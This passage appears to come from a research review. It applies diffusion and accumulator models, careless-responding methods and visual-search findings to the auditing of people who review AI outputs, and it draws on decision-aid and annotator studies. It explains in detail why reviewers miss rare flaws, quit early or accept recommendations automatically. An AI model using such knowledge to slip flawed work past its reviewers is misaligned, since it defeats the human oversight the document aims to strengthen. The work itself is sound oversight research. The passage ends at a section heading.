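For decades, researchers in educational testing have dealt with students who answer faster than anyone could read the question, especially when the result doesn't matter to them. Analysts usually set a minimum time for each question, either at the gap between two peaks in the response times or at the point where accuracy rises above chance, and treat any faster answer as a rapid guess. They can check this classification against the answer key, because rapid guesses should be right about as often as chance predicts.

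Schneider, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Response times in Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA)*, fitted a diffusion model to surveys about feelings, which have no answer key. In the study, 954 people aged 50 or over answered short surveys up to six times a day for a week, 29,067 in all. Each survey asked how angry, dejected, frustrated, lonely and stressed the person felt. The median time per question fell from 6.4 seconds in the first survey to 4.1 seconds after ten to twelve surveys. Over the week, boundary separation fell by about 0.8 standard deviations and the drift rate rose by about as much. Schneider and colleagues interpret this as less caution combined with easier access to one's feelings.

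Some of their results support using the model outside the laboratory. Estimates of each of the two parameters from separate sets of questions had correlations of 0.66 to 0.77, so people who appeared cautious or quick to find an answer on one set fairly consistently appeared so on another. People who were working when a survey arrived had lower drift rates, which slowed them down, and lower boundary separation, which sped them up. These effects partly cancelled out, so it was hard to tell from average response times that these people were slower to find an answer and less thorough. A distracted reviewer's average response time could look normal for the same reason.

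The main trend could also reflect careless responding, though. In the EZ-diffusion formulas, if answers stay equally consistent while response times become less variable, the estimated drift rate rises and the boundary separation falls. People who had learned to tap "not at all" five times in a row could produce the same pattern as people who had come to know their feelings better. Schneider and colleagues didn't compare their estimates with independent signs of carelessness, such as giving the same answer to every question, but they propose doing so as a next step.

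Other survey researchers model carelessness as a separate class of respondents. Uglanova, Nagy and Ulitzsch (2026) describe the usual version in *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding*. Attentive people's answers depend on the trait that the survey measures, while careless people's answers don't depend on the questions' content. The model estimates the probability that each respondent was careless. A probability of 0.6 leaves it unclear whether the person was careless, while 0.9 is fairly clear evidence that they were.

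Researchers argue that the classes are easier to separate when a questionnaire is long and some of its questions are worded in reverse. Someone who agrees both that they are talkative and that they are quiet has probably not read the questions. If every question were worded in the same direction, constant agreement could be sincere. Planted errors serve the same purpose in a review queue, because an attentive reviewer has to switch from approving to rejecting when she finds one.

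Most of these models classify people rather than individual responses, which would be too crude for a reviewer who lapses on half of the outputs she reviews. *A Beta Mixture Model for Careless Respondent Detection* acknowledges this limitation, since people may start a questionnaire attentively and become careless later. *Investigating dynamics in attentive and inattentive responding together with their contextual correlates* (Vogelsmeier, Uglanova and colleagues, 2024) addresses it for repeated daily surveys by letting people move between an attentive and a careless state, much as the hidden Markov models do. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* (Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues, 2021) adds response times, assuming that careless people move through a survey quickly.

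Uglanova and colleagues cite earlier studies in which these classifications agreed with other signs of carelessness, including failed attention checks, which are questions that tell respondents exactly which answer to choose. They also warn that two clearly separated classes may differ in something other than care. Similarly, a cluster of fast approvals in a review log could come from lapses or from an expert who needs only a glance at a familiar kind of command.

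## Whether the models hold for reviews that take minutes

Psychologists developed sequential sampling models for judgements that take a second or two. A permission prompt may take only a little longer, but reading a code change or comparing two long answers can take minutes. Every formula still holds if an analyst measures time in minutes instead of seconds. With that change, the careful reviewer from the earlier tables deliberates for 1.36 minutes. But a person who takes that long may not decide in the way the model describes.

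### Assumptions at risk

According to the expert guide by Boag and colleagues, the standard models assume that evidence accumulates in a single uninterrupted process from when the material appears until the response. They also assume that the drift rate and boundaries stay constant during that process, and that the decision has a clear start and ends in one response.

A long review can violate all of these assumptions. Suppose Anna reads nine files without problems in a code change and then one with a security flaw. The evidence favours approval for most of the review and turns against it at the end, so no single drift rate describes it. If her running total reaches the approval boundary before the tenth file, she approves without seeing the flaw. She may also lose patience and settle for less evidence as the minutes pass, which brings the boundaries closer together. The start of her decision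 is unclear if she discussed the change with a colleague before opening it, and the end is unclear if she makes up her mind and then spends five minutes writing comments.

The approval screen can cause a similar problem. If it keeps the "approve" button inactive for ten seconds to make people read, a reviewer who decided after two seconds and one who decided after nine will have nearly the same recorded time. For the same reason, the guide rules out experiments in which people must wait for a signal before answering.

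### Evidence from slower tasks

Researchers have often recommended using the diffusion model only for tasks with a mean response time below 1.5 seconds, because slower decisions are more likely to involve several stages. Boag and colleagues' review of safety-critical tasks suggests this rule is too strict. The review covers simulated air traffic control, ship surveillance and driving, as well as judgements of fingerprints and medical images. Standard models closely fitted decisions with mean times of 2 to 10 seconds, and the models' parameters changed with experimental conditions much as in faster tasks. For example, time pressure lowered thresholds, and clouds that partly hid the ships lowered accumulation rates.

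One experiment used a task that probably violates the assumption of a single accumulation. Lerche, von Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Diffusion Modeling and Intelligence*, describe this earlier work by two of them. Participants saw rectangles with red or blue borders and judged which colour covered the larger total area, which took about seven seconds. A typical strategy was to compare the rectangles pair by pair and remember the results. Even so, the model's parameters responded to experimental changes about as selectively as in fast tasks. The review by Boag and colleagues describes the same work, with mean times of up to 7.4 seconds, as simulation studies, but the data came from people.

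Lerche and colleagues then gave 125 people nine fast tasks, which took about 0.6 seconds per decision, and nine slower ones, which took about 3 seconds. Drift rates in the slower tasks helped explain intelligence-test scores beyond what the fast tasks did, so they appear to measure a real ability. Lerche and colleagues suggest that the model can work for slow tasks because the differences between the many small steps in a decision average out, so the whole process resembles a constant drift with noise.

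The averaging argument fits judgments about rectangles better than it fits code review. Each pair of rectangles adds a little to the total, but one security hole should outweigh nine sound files, and when the verdict depends on a single step, there is nothing to average.

The evidence also comes from decisions much shorter than a minute. The longest average in the safety-critical tasks was about ten seconds. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per permission prompt, which is within the tested range. The annotators studied by Schroeder and colleagues took 54 to 79 seconds per excerpt, five to eight times the longest tested average. A ten-minute code review would take about 60 times that average.

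Traffic researchers have gone further in modelling evidence that changes during a decision. In *Knowing When to Move*, Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 publications on decisions such as when to brake or cross a road. Nearly all used models in which the drift rate varied as the situation unfolded. This was possible because the distance and speed of an approaching car can be measured at every moment. Nobody has an equivalent measure for a half-read code change. The results were mixed on whether boundaries that fall over time improve the fit. Most of the studies that estimated parameters pooled data across participants, so they offer little support for conclusions about an individual reviewer.

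### Reading time and interruptions

Longer outputs take longer to read, which can distort the model's estimates. Suppose Anna reads each output to the end, which takes a minute on average, with a standard deviation of 30 seconds because the outputs differ in length. She then decides just as the careful reviewer does. The EZ-diffusion formulas assume a constant non-decision time, so they treat all the variation in reading time as variation in decision time. They give a drift rate of 0.18 instead of 1, which makes her look very slow to pick up evidence, and a boundary separation of 16.6 instead of 3, which makes her look extremely cautious. They also imply that she weighed the evidence for 42 seconds on average instead of 1.36.

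An analyst can reduce this distortion by letting non-decision time rise with the output's word count. But many people judge as they read, so some of the reading time belongs to the decision. Long outputs also tend to be harder to judge and have more places where a reviewer could miss a flaw, so length may affect the drift rate too. The total time does not show how much of length's effect belongs to each parameter. Difficulty ratings from people who have not seen the reviewer's verdicts would help, but collecting them takes extra work.

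The relation between review time and the length of a change is informative even without a sequential sampling model. If Ben approves changes of 50 lines and 1,000 lines equally quickly, he is almost certainly not reading the long ones in full. He may know where the serious flaws tend to be, so this finding is a reason to test him with flawed outputs rather than proof of rubber-stamping.

Interruptions distort the times further. One ten-minute phone call in a hundred reviews would raise the variance of Anna's response times about fivefold. Researchers can add a separate process to the model for unusually slow responses or for mind wandering, or delete the slowest responses. *No stone unturned* (Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues, 2026) used a cutoff of three minutes for searches that normally took about 20 seconds, and six minutes for those that normally took about 40 seconds. These cutoffs removed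 only 23 of more than 12,000 searches. A cutoff is riskier at work, because a careful review of a difficult change can last as long as a phone call. Stopping the clock when the mouse and keyboard are idle doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a reviewer who is thinking hard may not touch them.

### Stopping the search too early

Looking for flaws resembles searching more than weighing evidence. A reviewer can reject an output as soon as she finds one serious flaw, but she has to check all of it to approve it with confidence. Psychologists study this kind of task in research on visual search, where people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and report whether it is there.

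*Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments* explains the multiple decision model, a leading account that treats a search as a series of yes-or-no decisions about individual items. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe the model's two thresholds in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. The identification threshold is the amount of evidence a person needs before calling an item the target. The quitting threshold is how long the person searches before answering that there is no target.

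A simplified example shows how the two thresholds affect a review. A code change has 20 parts, and checking each part takes six seconds. A flawed change has one flawed part, which is equally likely to be any of the 20. The reviewers never reject a sound part.

| Reviewer | Parts checked before approving | Chance of recognising the flaw when checking its part | Flawed changes stopped | Time to approve | Mean time to reject |
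|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 20 | 90% | 90% | 120 s | 63 s |
| Quits early | 10 | 90% | 45% | 60 s | 33 s |
| Overlooks flaws | 20 | 45% | 45% | 120 s | 63 s |

The reviewer who quits early and the one who overlooks flaws block the same share of flawed changes, but checking more parts would help only the one who quits early. An auditor can tell them apart by their approval times. The auditor could also vary the position of a planted error, since someone who reads from top to bottom and quits early will mainly miss flaws near the end.

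All three reviewers reject in about half the time they take to approve, because they stop when they find a flaw. None of them starts out biased toward rejection, but an analyst who fitted the diffusion model might attribute the quick rejections to a starting point near the rejection boundary.

### When flaws are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. The multiple decision model explains this by a shift in both thresholds, so that people who rarely find anything quit sooner and need more evidence to call something a target.

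Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to measure the effect of target rarity. Rarity made people more reluctant to report a target by about 1.8 standard deviations, though this estimate is probably too high because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. It did not reliably change people's ability to tell targets from other items. Quitting early should reduce that ability, since a person who hasn't looked at half of a display can't tell whether the target is there. The combined results therefore point more towards the identification threshold than towards early quitting.

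Incomplete search also matters. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that eye-tracking studies attribute more than a third of the cancers radiologists miss to never looking at the surrounding area. The explanation may also depend on the task. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* concludes that, in displays that change over time, the important threshold is the one an item must pass to attract attention at all.

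The task in the experiments by Dewis and colleagues comes closest to opening files in a review, because participants had to uncover what they were searching. They rotated four or eight virtual cubes to look for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in half of the searches for one group and in 10% for the other. The second group missed it more often, but searched just as long and as thoroughly. When there was no T, both groups uncovered about 95% of the cube faces. The T had been in view in about 92% of the second group's misses. A reviewer could likewise open every file, take plenty of time and still miss the flaw. But the sessions lasted only about 45 minutes, so they do not show whether people remain thorough after months of uneventful reviews.

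Laboratory results may also exaggerate the effect of rarity on reviewers. Caruso and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they were told after each answer whether it was right. Reviewers seldom get this feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people became more willing to place items in a category as that category became rarer. An annotator who rarely sees harmful content might therefore start labeling milder content as harmful.

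People also give up a search sooner when they have been finding targets quickly. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* tested this by secretly inserting targets during the search to control how soon people found them. When targets appeared after two seconds, people gave up on displays without a target more than three seconds (25%) sooner than in a control experiment. Reviewers could likewise learn to stop looking early if planted errors are too easy to spot.

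Making people slow down does not reliably improve detection. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a project that tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including forced delays. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms.

### Short judgements, stages and activity logs

An organisation could divide a long review into short judgements, for example by asking for a verdict on each file or factual claim. Each judgement would have a clearer start and end, and many would take less than ten seconds. But reviewers could miss flaws that arise from how two files work together. Flaws would also be much rarer, because if 5% of changes are flawed and each flawed change has one bad part out of 20, only 0.25% of the parts are flawed. Reviewers would have to click through many more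 harmless items, and an analyst would have even fewer rejections from which to estimate the parameters.

When several parts are on the screen at once, the analyst also has to decide when each judgement starts. Boag and colleagues report a ship-surveillance study that compared two possibilities. Response time should be measured from when each ship appears if people considered the ships in parallel, or from the previous response if they took them one at a time. The wrong choice produced a very poor fit, so analysts can sometimes use response times to infer how people organise their work.

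Multi-stage models cover the whole review and represent its steps separately, but different sequences of steps can produce the same total time. Suppose a reviewer makes four checks in a row, with exponentially distributed durations averaging 15 seconds each. Two longer checks averaging 30 seconds each, with a suitable distribution of durations, would produce exactly the same distribution of total times, so we could not tell from the totals whether she made two checks or four, however many reviews we recorded. Boag and colleagues warn that some of these models are also very slow to fit, and that their hidden steps may be hard to identify outside the laboratory.

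Logs of scrolling and opened files can supply some of the missing information, because they show how much of the total time a reviewer spent on each part. They also give direct evidence of incomplete reviews. If a reviewer never opened or otherwise saw the file that contained the flaw, her approval can't have depended on it. But opening a file is weak evidence that she evaluated it, since some participants missed a T that was in full view.

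## What experiments on decision aids and advice have found

An AI system that submits an output for review is in effect recommending its approval. To study how such recommendations affect people, psychologists give participants automated advice that is sometimes wrong. Some have fitted sequential sampling models to the results. They attribute the influence of advice to different model parameters, partly because they made different comparisons.

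### An aid that is right nine times in ten

Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021), in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, had 24 people watch a simulated air traffic display. Two aircraft flew towards a crossing point, and participants had eight seconds to judge whether they would come too close to each other (a conflict). Each person made 2,400 judgements over two days. For half of the judgements, an automated aid showed its verdict, "conflict" or "non-conflict", beside each aircraft. For the other half, a meaningless row of symbols appeared instead.

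The aid was wrong on one trial in ten, or 120 times per person. The researchers told participants that it was highly reliable but not perfect. To see what the advice changed, the researchers matched the aided trials with unaided ones in which the aircraft had the same speeds and distances.

| Trials | Accuracy | Mean time of correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 94% | 2.08 s |
| Matched trials without the aid | 89% | 2.03 s |
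| Aid wrong | 73% | 2.48 s |
| Matched trials without the aid | 89% | 2.02 s |

The participants were clearly not rubber-stamping the advice, because they were right on 73% of the trials where the aid failed. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right on none of those trials. But the aid improved their accuracy only slightly overall. Their accuracy across all aided trials works out at about 92%, compared with 90% for the aid alone and 89% for people alone.

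Blind acceptance on some trials can't explain these results either. Participants would have had to accept the aid's advice blindly on 45% of trials to raise their accuracy from 89% to 94% when it was right, and their accuracy when it was wrong would have fallen to 49%. A moderate push towards the advice on every trial comes much closer to the results. In the diffusion model with a neutral start, 89% accuracy corresponds to a drift rate times boundary separation (va) of 2.09. Adding 0.9 to va when the advice is right gives 95% accuracy, and subtracting 0.9 when it is wrong gives 77%.

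The people who gained more from right advice also lost more from wrong advice, with a correlation of 0.79. This suggests that they differed mainly in how much weight they gave the advice, rather than in how well they could tell when it was wrong.

The bonus scheme gave participants a strong reason to look at the aircraft. For each block of 600 aided trials, Strickland and colleagues calculated the bonus in Australian dollars as

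bonus = (5/600) × (correct − 9 × wrongly accepted − wrongly rejected − unanswered)

A participant who accepted everything would have given 540 correct answers and wrongly accepted 60 recommendations. Since 9 × 60 is also 540, the bonus would have been zero. Participants didn't know the exact weights, but they were told in the instructions that accepting wrong advice would cost much more than rejecting right advice.

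Even so, participants seem to have relied on the aid too much. At the average accuracies in the table, a participant would earn about $3.11 per aided block, while someone who ignored the aid and was right 89% of the time would earn about $3.46. Many reviewers face weaker incentives, because approving saves them time and a missed flaw may never be traced back to them. Strickland and colleagues expect that people might use advice differently when accepting a wrong recommendation has little consequence.

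### Excitation and inhibition

To explain how the advice worked, Strickland and colleagues fitted the linear ballistic accumulator (LBA), with one accumulator for "conflict" and one for "non-conflict". Advice can affect the race between them in two ways. Excitation speeds up the accumulator for the response that the aid recommends, and inhibition slows down the accumulator for the other response:

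rate of the recommended response = unaided rate + excitation

rate of the other response = unaided rate − inhibition

Suppose Anna reviews a flawed output that an AI system recommends approving. Without the recommendation, her "approve" accumulator would rise by 1 unit per second and her "reject" accumulator by 2. Both start at zero and have a threshold of 3, and this example leaves out random variation.

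| Effect of the recommendation | "Approve" rate | "Reject" rate | Verdict | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 | Reject | 1.50 s |
| Inhibition of 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Reject | 2.50 s |
| Inhibition of 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Approve | 3.00 s |
| Excitation of 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 | Reject | 1.50 s |
| Excitation of 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | Approve | 1.36 s |

Either mechanism can lead Anna to approve the flawed output, but excitation makes the wrong approval fast and inhibition makes it slow. Inhibition also delays her correct rejections.

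The difference matters most if Anna doesn't look at the output, because neither accumulator then receives any evidence from it. With an excitation of 1.2, the recommendation alone carries "approve" to the threshold in 2.5 seconds. Inhibition can only slow "reject", so neither accumulator rises and Anna gives no verdict until she looks. For this reason, Strickland and colleagues regard inhibition as a way of using advice without depending on it entirely.

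The evidence was strong for inhibition and much weaker for excitation. The inhibition estimate was about 10 to 13 times its statistical uncertainty, and the excitation estimate only two to three times. In simulations from the fitted model, inhibition accounted for most of the gain from correct advice and most of the errors and delays caused by wrong advice. Participants with more inhibition benefited more from correct advice, while those with more excitation lost more accuracy when the advice was wrong. Thresholds barely changed when the aid was present.

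The response times are consistent with these results. Correct answers took almost half a second longer when the aid was wrong, as inhibition predicts, and were no faster when it was right. Strickland and colleagues suggest looking for this pattern in workplaces with too few decisions to fit a model.

But inhibition is weaker evidence of genuine evaluation than it may seem. In the fitted model, rates vary randomly and can't fall below zero, so even an accumulator that receives no evidence rises a little on every trial. One of the two accumulators would eventually reach its threshold without any evidence from the display, and inhibition would make it more likely to be the one for the recommended response. The researchers did not track where participants looked, so the claim that participants always sampled the display first is an inference from the model.

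Strong inhibition could lead reviewers to rubber-stamp outputs even when they examine them. In the table, with an inhibition of 1.2, Anna studies the flawed output for three seconds and then approves it. She would approve every flawed output this way if the recommendation always suppressed her objections that strongly.

An auditor who fits the diffusion model can't separate excitation of approval from inhibition of rejection. The model has a single running total, and both mechanisms push it towards approval, so both would appear as approval drift. Even with the LBA, an auditor would need to compare the reviewer's decisions with ones made without a recommendation, which are hard to obtain when the AI system's output is itself under review.

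### When the aid is better than the person

The aid in the first experiment was about as accurate as the participants. In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2023) compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time in the same kind of air traffic task. The more reliable aid had larger effects on choices and response times, and participants trusted it more.

The mechanism also changed with the aid's reliability. Participants used the 75% aid mainly as an adviser and accumulated little evidence directly from its recommendations. With the 95% aid, they did accumulate evidence directly from the advice, which is called excitation in the earlier study. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) sum up the two experiments in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* by saying that people rely largely on inhibition until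 an aid becomes more reliable than they are.

This is the most worrying result for the review of AI outputs, because it suggests that people move towards automatic acceptance as systems improve. Excitation does not prove that acceptance has become automatic, because it adds to the evidence from the display. A response is blind only if the advice reaches the threshold before that evidence has any influence. Participants who answered correctly despite wrong advice were slower than on matched unaided trials, so some of them must still have been weighing the advice against the display.

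Greater reliance may even have been rational, because participants in the first experiment were right only 89% of the time alone, and they would have done better by accepting everything from an aid that was right 95% of the time. People can also use a good aid too little. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people consistently fell short of the accuracy they could have reached by making the best use of a diagnostic aid.

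Participants who accumulated more evidence directly from the advice also reported more trust in the aid. This is consistent with the idea that trust makes people accept advice more automatically, but a correlation can't show which causes which. In the first experiment, trust ratings had no significant association with how much people gained or lost from the advice, though 24 participants is a small sample for such a test.

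In their tutorial, Strickland and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which participants sometimes had a second task, giving a special response to aircraft with certain call signs. Excitation was weak throughout and weaker with the second task, although one might expect busy people to rely more on advice. The data were about 15 times as likely if excitation differed between the two conditions as if it did not. Inhibition was clear when people had both tasks, but the evidence for and against it was evenly balanced when they had only one.

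The extra work therefore did not lead people to accept the advice directly. But the second task gave them a reason to look, since anyone who answered on the advice alone would have missed the call signs. A reviewer whose other work is in a different window has no such reason, so this experiment provides little evidence about ordinary distraction.

### Agreeing with advice about X-rays

In the experiments in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), people saw an X-ray with a line of text such as "AI: Fractured" and pressed one key to agree or another to disagree. If they took too long, they saw a message to hurry. Because they judged the advice itself, this task is much closer to approving or rejecting an output than the air traffic task, in which participants classified aircraft and the advice was supplementary.

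The researchers analysed data from 46 people in each of two experiments. Participants were recruited online and did not need medical expertise. Each person judged 196 images twice, once with advice labelled as coming from an AI system and once with advice labelled as human. In the first experiment the human advice supposedly came from other participants, and in the second from trained radiologists. The advice was right on about 65% of trials in the first experiment and 60% in the second.

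The study was about algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm's advice even when it is better than a person's. People took longer to respond to AI advice than to human advice, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 milliseconds in the second, but they agreed with it almost as often. Agreement did not differ in the first experiment. In the second, it differed mainly when the advice was right and the image showed no fracture. In those cases, people agreed with 92% of the advice supposedly from radiologists and 88% of the AI's.

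Van Maanen and colleagues fitted the LBA with an "agree" and a "disagree" accumulator. Accumulation rates were nearly the same for both sources, but thresholds tended to be higher for AI advice. They conclude that algorithm aversion is a form of caution in which people want more evidence before they either accept or reject an algorithm's advice.

The size of the estimates fits the delays. In the first experiment, the threshold for agreeing with right advice was 0.39 units higher for AI advice, and evidence for agreement accumulated at about 4 units per second, so reaching the higher threshold would take about 0.1 seconds longer. In the second experiment, it would take 0.04 seconds longer.

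The evidence for extra caution is weaker in the second experiment. In the first, the probability that the threshold was higher for AI advice was between 82% and 99%, depending on the response and on whether the advice was right. In the second, it was between 70% and 83% in three cases and only 31% in the fourth. In the first experiment, a coding error also made the AI advice less accurate than the human advice (64% against 67%), which could have made people a little warier of it. Van Maanen and colleagues did not ask participants whether they believed the labels.

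An AI label may make people slightly more careful, at least for half an hour. This somewhat eases the concern about rubber-stamping, but an extra tenth of a second offers little protection, and the effect may disappear in people who use the same system every day.

The participants evaluated the advice rather than approving it automatically. They agreed with 82% of right advice and 26% of wrong advice in the first experiment, and with 84% and 22% in the second. The accumulation rates also support this conclusion. Subtracting the "disagree" rate from the "agree" rate gives a rough counterpart to the diffusion model's drift rate. In the first experiment, this difference was 1.95 for right advice and −2.51 for wrong advice. Half the gap between these values, the counterpart of quality sensitivity, is 2.23. Their average, the counterpart of approval drift, is −0.28, so the evidence did not lean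 towards agreement.

Van Maanen and colleagues report a bias towards agreement in the decision thresholds, meaning that people needed less evidence to agree with advice than to disagree with it. This effect was between 5 and 30 times larger than the difference between AI and human advice. If so, people's readiness to agree matters far more than the source of the advice, but this conclusion depends on a questionable feature of the model.

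### Thresholds that depend on the right answer

The model's thresholds could differ depending on whether the advice was right or wrong. This is circular, because participants could not base their thresholds on whether the advice was right before they knew whether it was.

Strickland and colleagues ruled out such thresholds in their model for this reason. They did test a version in which thresholds depended on the aid's recommendation, which people could see on the screen, but found no support for it.

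Van Maanen and colleagues' estimates show why the restriction matters. Each cell gives the threshold for agreeing, then the threshold for disagreeing.

| Experiment and source | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First, AI | 3.90 / 3.83 | 2.84 / 4.57 |
| First, other participants | 3.51 / 3.68 | 2.58 / 4.43 |
| Second, AI | 4.37 / 3.01 | 3.03 / 4.43 |
| Second, radiologists | 4.18 / 3.13 | 2.90 / 4.23 |

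A general lean towards agreement should appear in both columns, but it appears consistently only when the advice was wrong. When the advice was right, the thresholds for agreeing and disagreeing were almost equal in the first experiment, and in the second people apparently needed much more evidence to agree than to disagree. Averaged over right and wrong advice, the threshold for agreeing was 0.8 to 1.0 lower than the threshold for disagreeing in the first experiment, but at most 0.14 lower in the second.

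In seven of the eight comparisons, the estimated threshold was lower for the mistaken response. This looks more like a result of fitting the model to people's errors than a preference for agreeing with the advice. Versions in which thresholds did not depend on whether the advice was correct fitted clearly worse in both experiments, so they miss something in the data, though it may not be a difference in thresholds.

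One possible explanation is how the models treated random variation in the accumulation rates. Van Maanen and colleagues fixed this variation at the same value for both accumulators, while Strickland and colleagues let it differ between the correct and incorrect responses. Accumulation rates can reasonably depend on which response is correct, because they describe the evidence in the image. If evidence for the incorrect response varied more from image to image, fitting a model that could not represent this might instead produce a lower threshold estimate for that response. Nobody has tested this explanation on the X-ray data.

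The objection weakens the finding about caution less. Participants saw the AI or human label throughout a block of trials, so they could have set their thresholds by it in advance, and the longer response times don't depend on the model. The lean towards agreement has no such independent support. An auditor who labels outputs as good or flawed could make the same mistake by letting a reviewer's thresholds vary with those labels. The fit would improve, but the model would wrongly attribute part of the reviewer's ability to tell good outputs from flawed ones to the thresholds.

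### Choosing whether to ask an AI or a person

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, studied an earlier step, the choice of whom to consult. They gave 102 Colombian students 30 short scenarios in which someone needed guidance, either on facts or on personal relationships. Students moved a slider left for an AI agent, such as ChatGPT, or right for a human. The researchers treated the chosen side as a decision and fitted a hierarchical diffusion model to the decisions and response times.

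The average drift rate was −1.26 for factual scenarios and 0.70 for social ones, with negative values leading towards the AI. The relative starting point was 0.52, close to neutral, and boundary separation differed only modestly. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas conclude that context changes how people accumulate evidence rather than their initial bias. They also suggest that students defer to AI on factual matters quickly and without much scrutiny.

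The students' preferences are plausible, but the model could hardly have attributed them to anything except drift rate or boundary separation. It let those two parameters vary between scenarios but gave every scenario the same starting point, so it could not show a difference in starting point between factual and social scenarios. This restriction is reasonable, since students could not lean towards an answer because of a scenario they had not yet read. But it is the researchers' assumption, and the data can't confirm it.

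The neutral starting point is also hard to interpret. The AI was always on the left and the human on the right, so a bias towards the AI could have cancelled out a bias towards moving the slider right. Randomly swapping the sides would have separated the two biases.

The response times have a similar weakness because they include the time students spent reading the scenario and adjusting the slider. The model assigned a single non-decision time of about 2.4 seconds to all 30 scenarios, so a longer text or a more careful adjustment would look like a slower decision. Each student answered each scenario only once, so there were no repeated decisions from which to estimate these delays separately.

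As support for the model, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas report that drift rates correlated with slider positions, at 0.74 for the average student. This is much weaker evidence than it seems, because they estimated the drift rates from choices made with the same slider, so the two measures were bound to be related. The calculation also used each scenario's average drift rate for every student, so the correlation shows that students largely agreed about which scenarios suited an AI. The percentage of students who chose the human in each scenario would probably have correlated with slider positions about as well, and calculating it requires no model.

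The drift rates also don't show a lack of scrutiny, because a strong drift towards the AI could come from thoughtless deference or from a well-founded view that chatbots are good at factual questions. Students received no answer from either source, so they had nothing to check. The study concerns how much people trust AI systems before seeing an answer, and it can't show whether they would approve a bad output.

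### Advice from other people

Advice from people affects quick judgements in a similar way. Van der Biest, Verschooren and colleagues (2025) had 199 people judge whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right while an animated face told them its answer (*Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness*). On difficult trials, the advice was right 78% of the time. Participants were correct on 79% of these trials when the advice was right and 61% when it was wrong. Whether the face looked trustworthy made no difference.

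When the advice was right, participants answered 259 milliseconds faster if they agreed with it than if they disagreed. When it was wrong, they answered 105 milliseconds slower if they agreed. These figures combine the effects of agreeing and of being correct, because agreeing with right advice also means giving the correct answer. If the two effects add, correct answers were about 180 milliseconds faster than wrong ones, and agreement itself saved only about 75 milliseconds.

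In reviews where the AI is usually right, approvals could therefore be much faster than rejections mainly because approvals tend to be correct, rather than because reviewers habitually agree.

Van der Biest and colleagues did not fit a sequential sampling model, so their data don't show whether the advice changed the drift rate. The face spoke 300 milliseconds after the dots appeared, too late for its answer to affect where accumulation started. The answer could have shifted the accumulated evidence towards one boundary all at once or steadily during the rest of the decision.

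### Why the studies locate the effect in different places

Advice changed accumulation rates in the air traffic experiments, the AI label raised thresholds in the X-ray experiments, and the type of scenario changed drift rates in the student survey. These findings conflict less than they seem to because the studies made different comparisons. Strickland and colleagues compared advice with no advice. Van Maanen and colleagues always gave advice and changed its supposed source, so they could not measure the effect of the advice itself. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas gave no advice.

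The timing of the information may also matter. The X-ray participants knew throughout each block of trials whether the advice came from an AI, so they could decide beforehand how careful to be. In the air traffic task, the recommendation changed from trial to trial and appeared alongside the aircraft, so it could act as further evidence. But expectations formed in advance sometimes also change drift rates, so timing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

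The rest of the disagreement comes from the models. Each team decided in advance which parameters could differ between conditions, so an effect could appear only in those parameters. The clearest example is the tendency towards agreement in the X-ray experiments, which depends on thresholds that the air traffic researchers would not have allowed. Nobody has fitted the same set of models to all the data, which would show how much of the disagreement remains.

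The air traffic results are the most useful for auditing. Strickland and colleagues included an unaided condition, collected many decisions per person and knew the right answer for every trial. They also found the pattern that an auditor would most like to detect, a shift from using advice to accepting it directly. But their participants made each judgement in about two seconds and received feedback after every mistake, which reviewers of AI outputs seldom get.

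None of these studies tested whether the models can identify an individual rubber-stamper. Their main conclusions came from group averages, and where they compared individuals, they correlated one measure with another. Validating a classifier would require some participants known to be accepting advice without checking it, for example because the experimenters had told them to, and others known to be checking it. The experimenters could then count how often the estimates put a person in the wrong group. Without those error rates, a high excitation estimate for one reviewer is a reason to investigate, but it can't support an accusation.

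## Response times in the preference data used to train models

To train better reward models, several research groups have proposed using the time annotators take to choose between two AI responses. Their methods rely on the same diffusion model that an auditor would fit, but they treat a fast answer as a sign of a strong preference, while an auditor would wonder whether the annotator had read the responses.

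### What a choice leaves out

Developers usually assume that each response has a numerical reward, and that annotators are more likely to choose the response with the higher one. In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard version of this idea, the probability of choosing response A over response B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. Developers then adjust the reward model until it gives a high probability to the choices that annotators actually made.

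A single choice shows which response someone preferred, but not by how much. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why preference strength matters. First, an AI system may have to choose between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre, and the right choice depends on how much worse the catastrophe is. Second, preference strength helps a reward model generalise. If people strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, they probably prefer B to C, even if nobody has asked them to compare those two.

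Asking many people about the same pair would help measure how strong a preference is, because a stronger preference produces a larger majority. But developers often collect only one label per pair, and the majority grows little once a preference is strong.

### Adding the decision time

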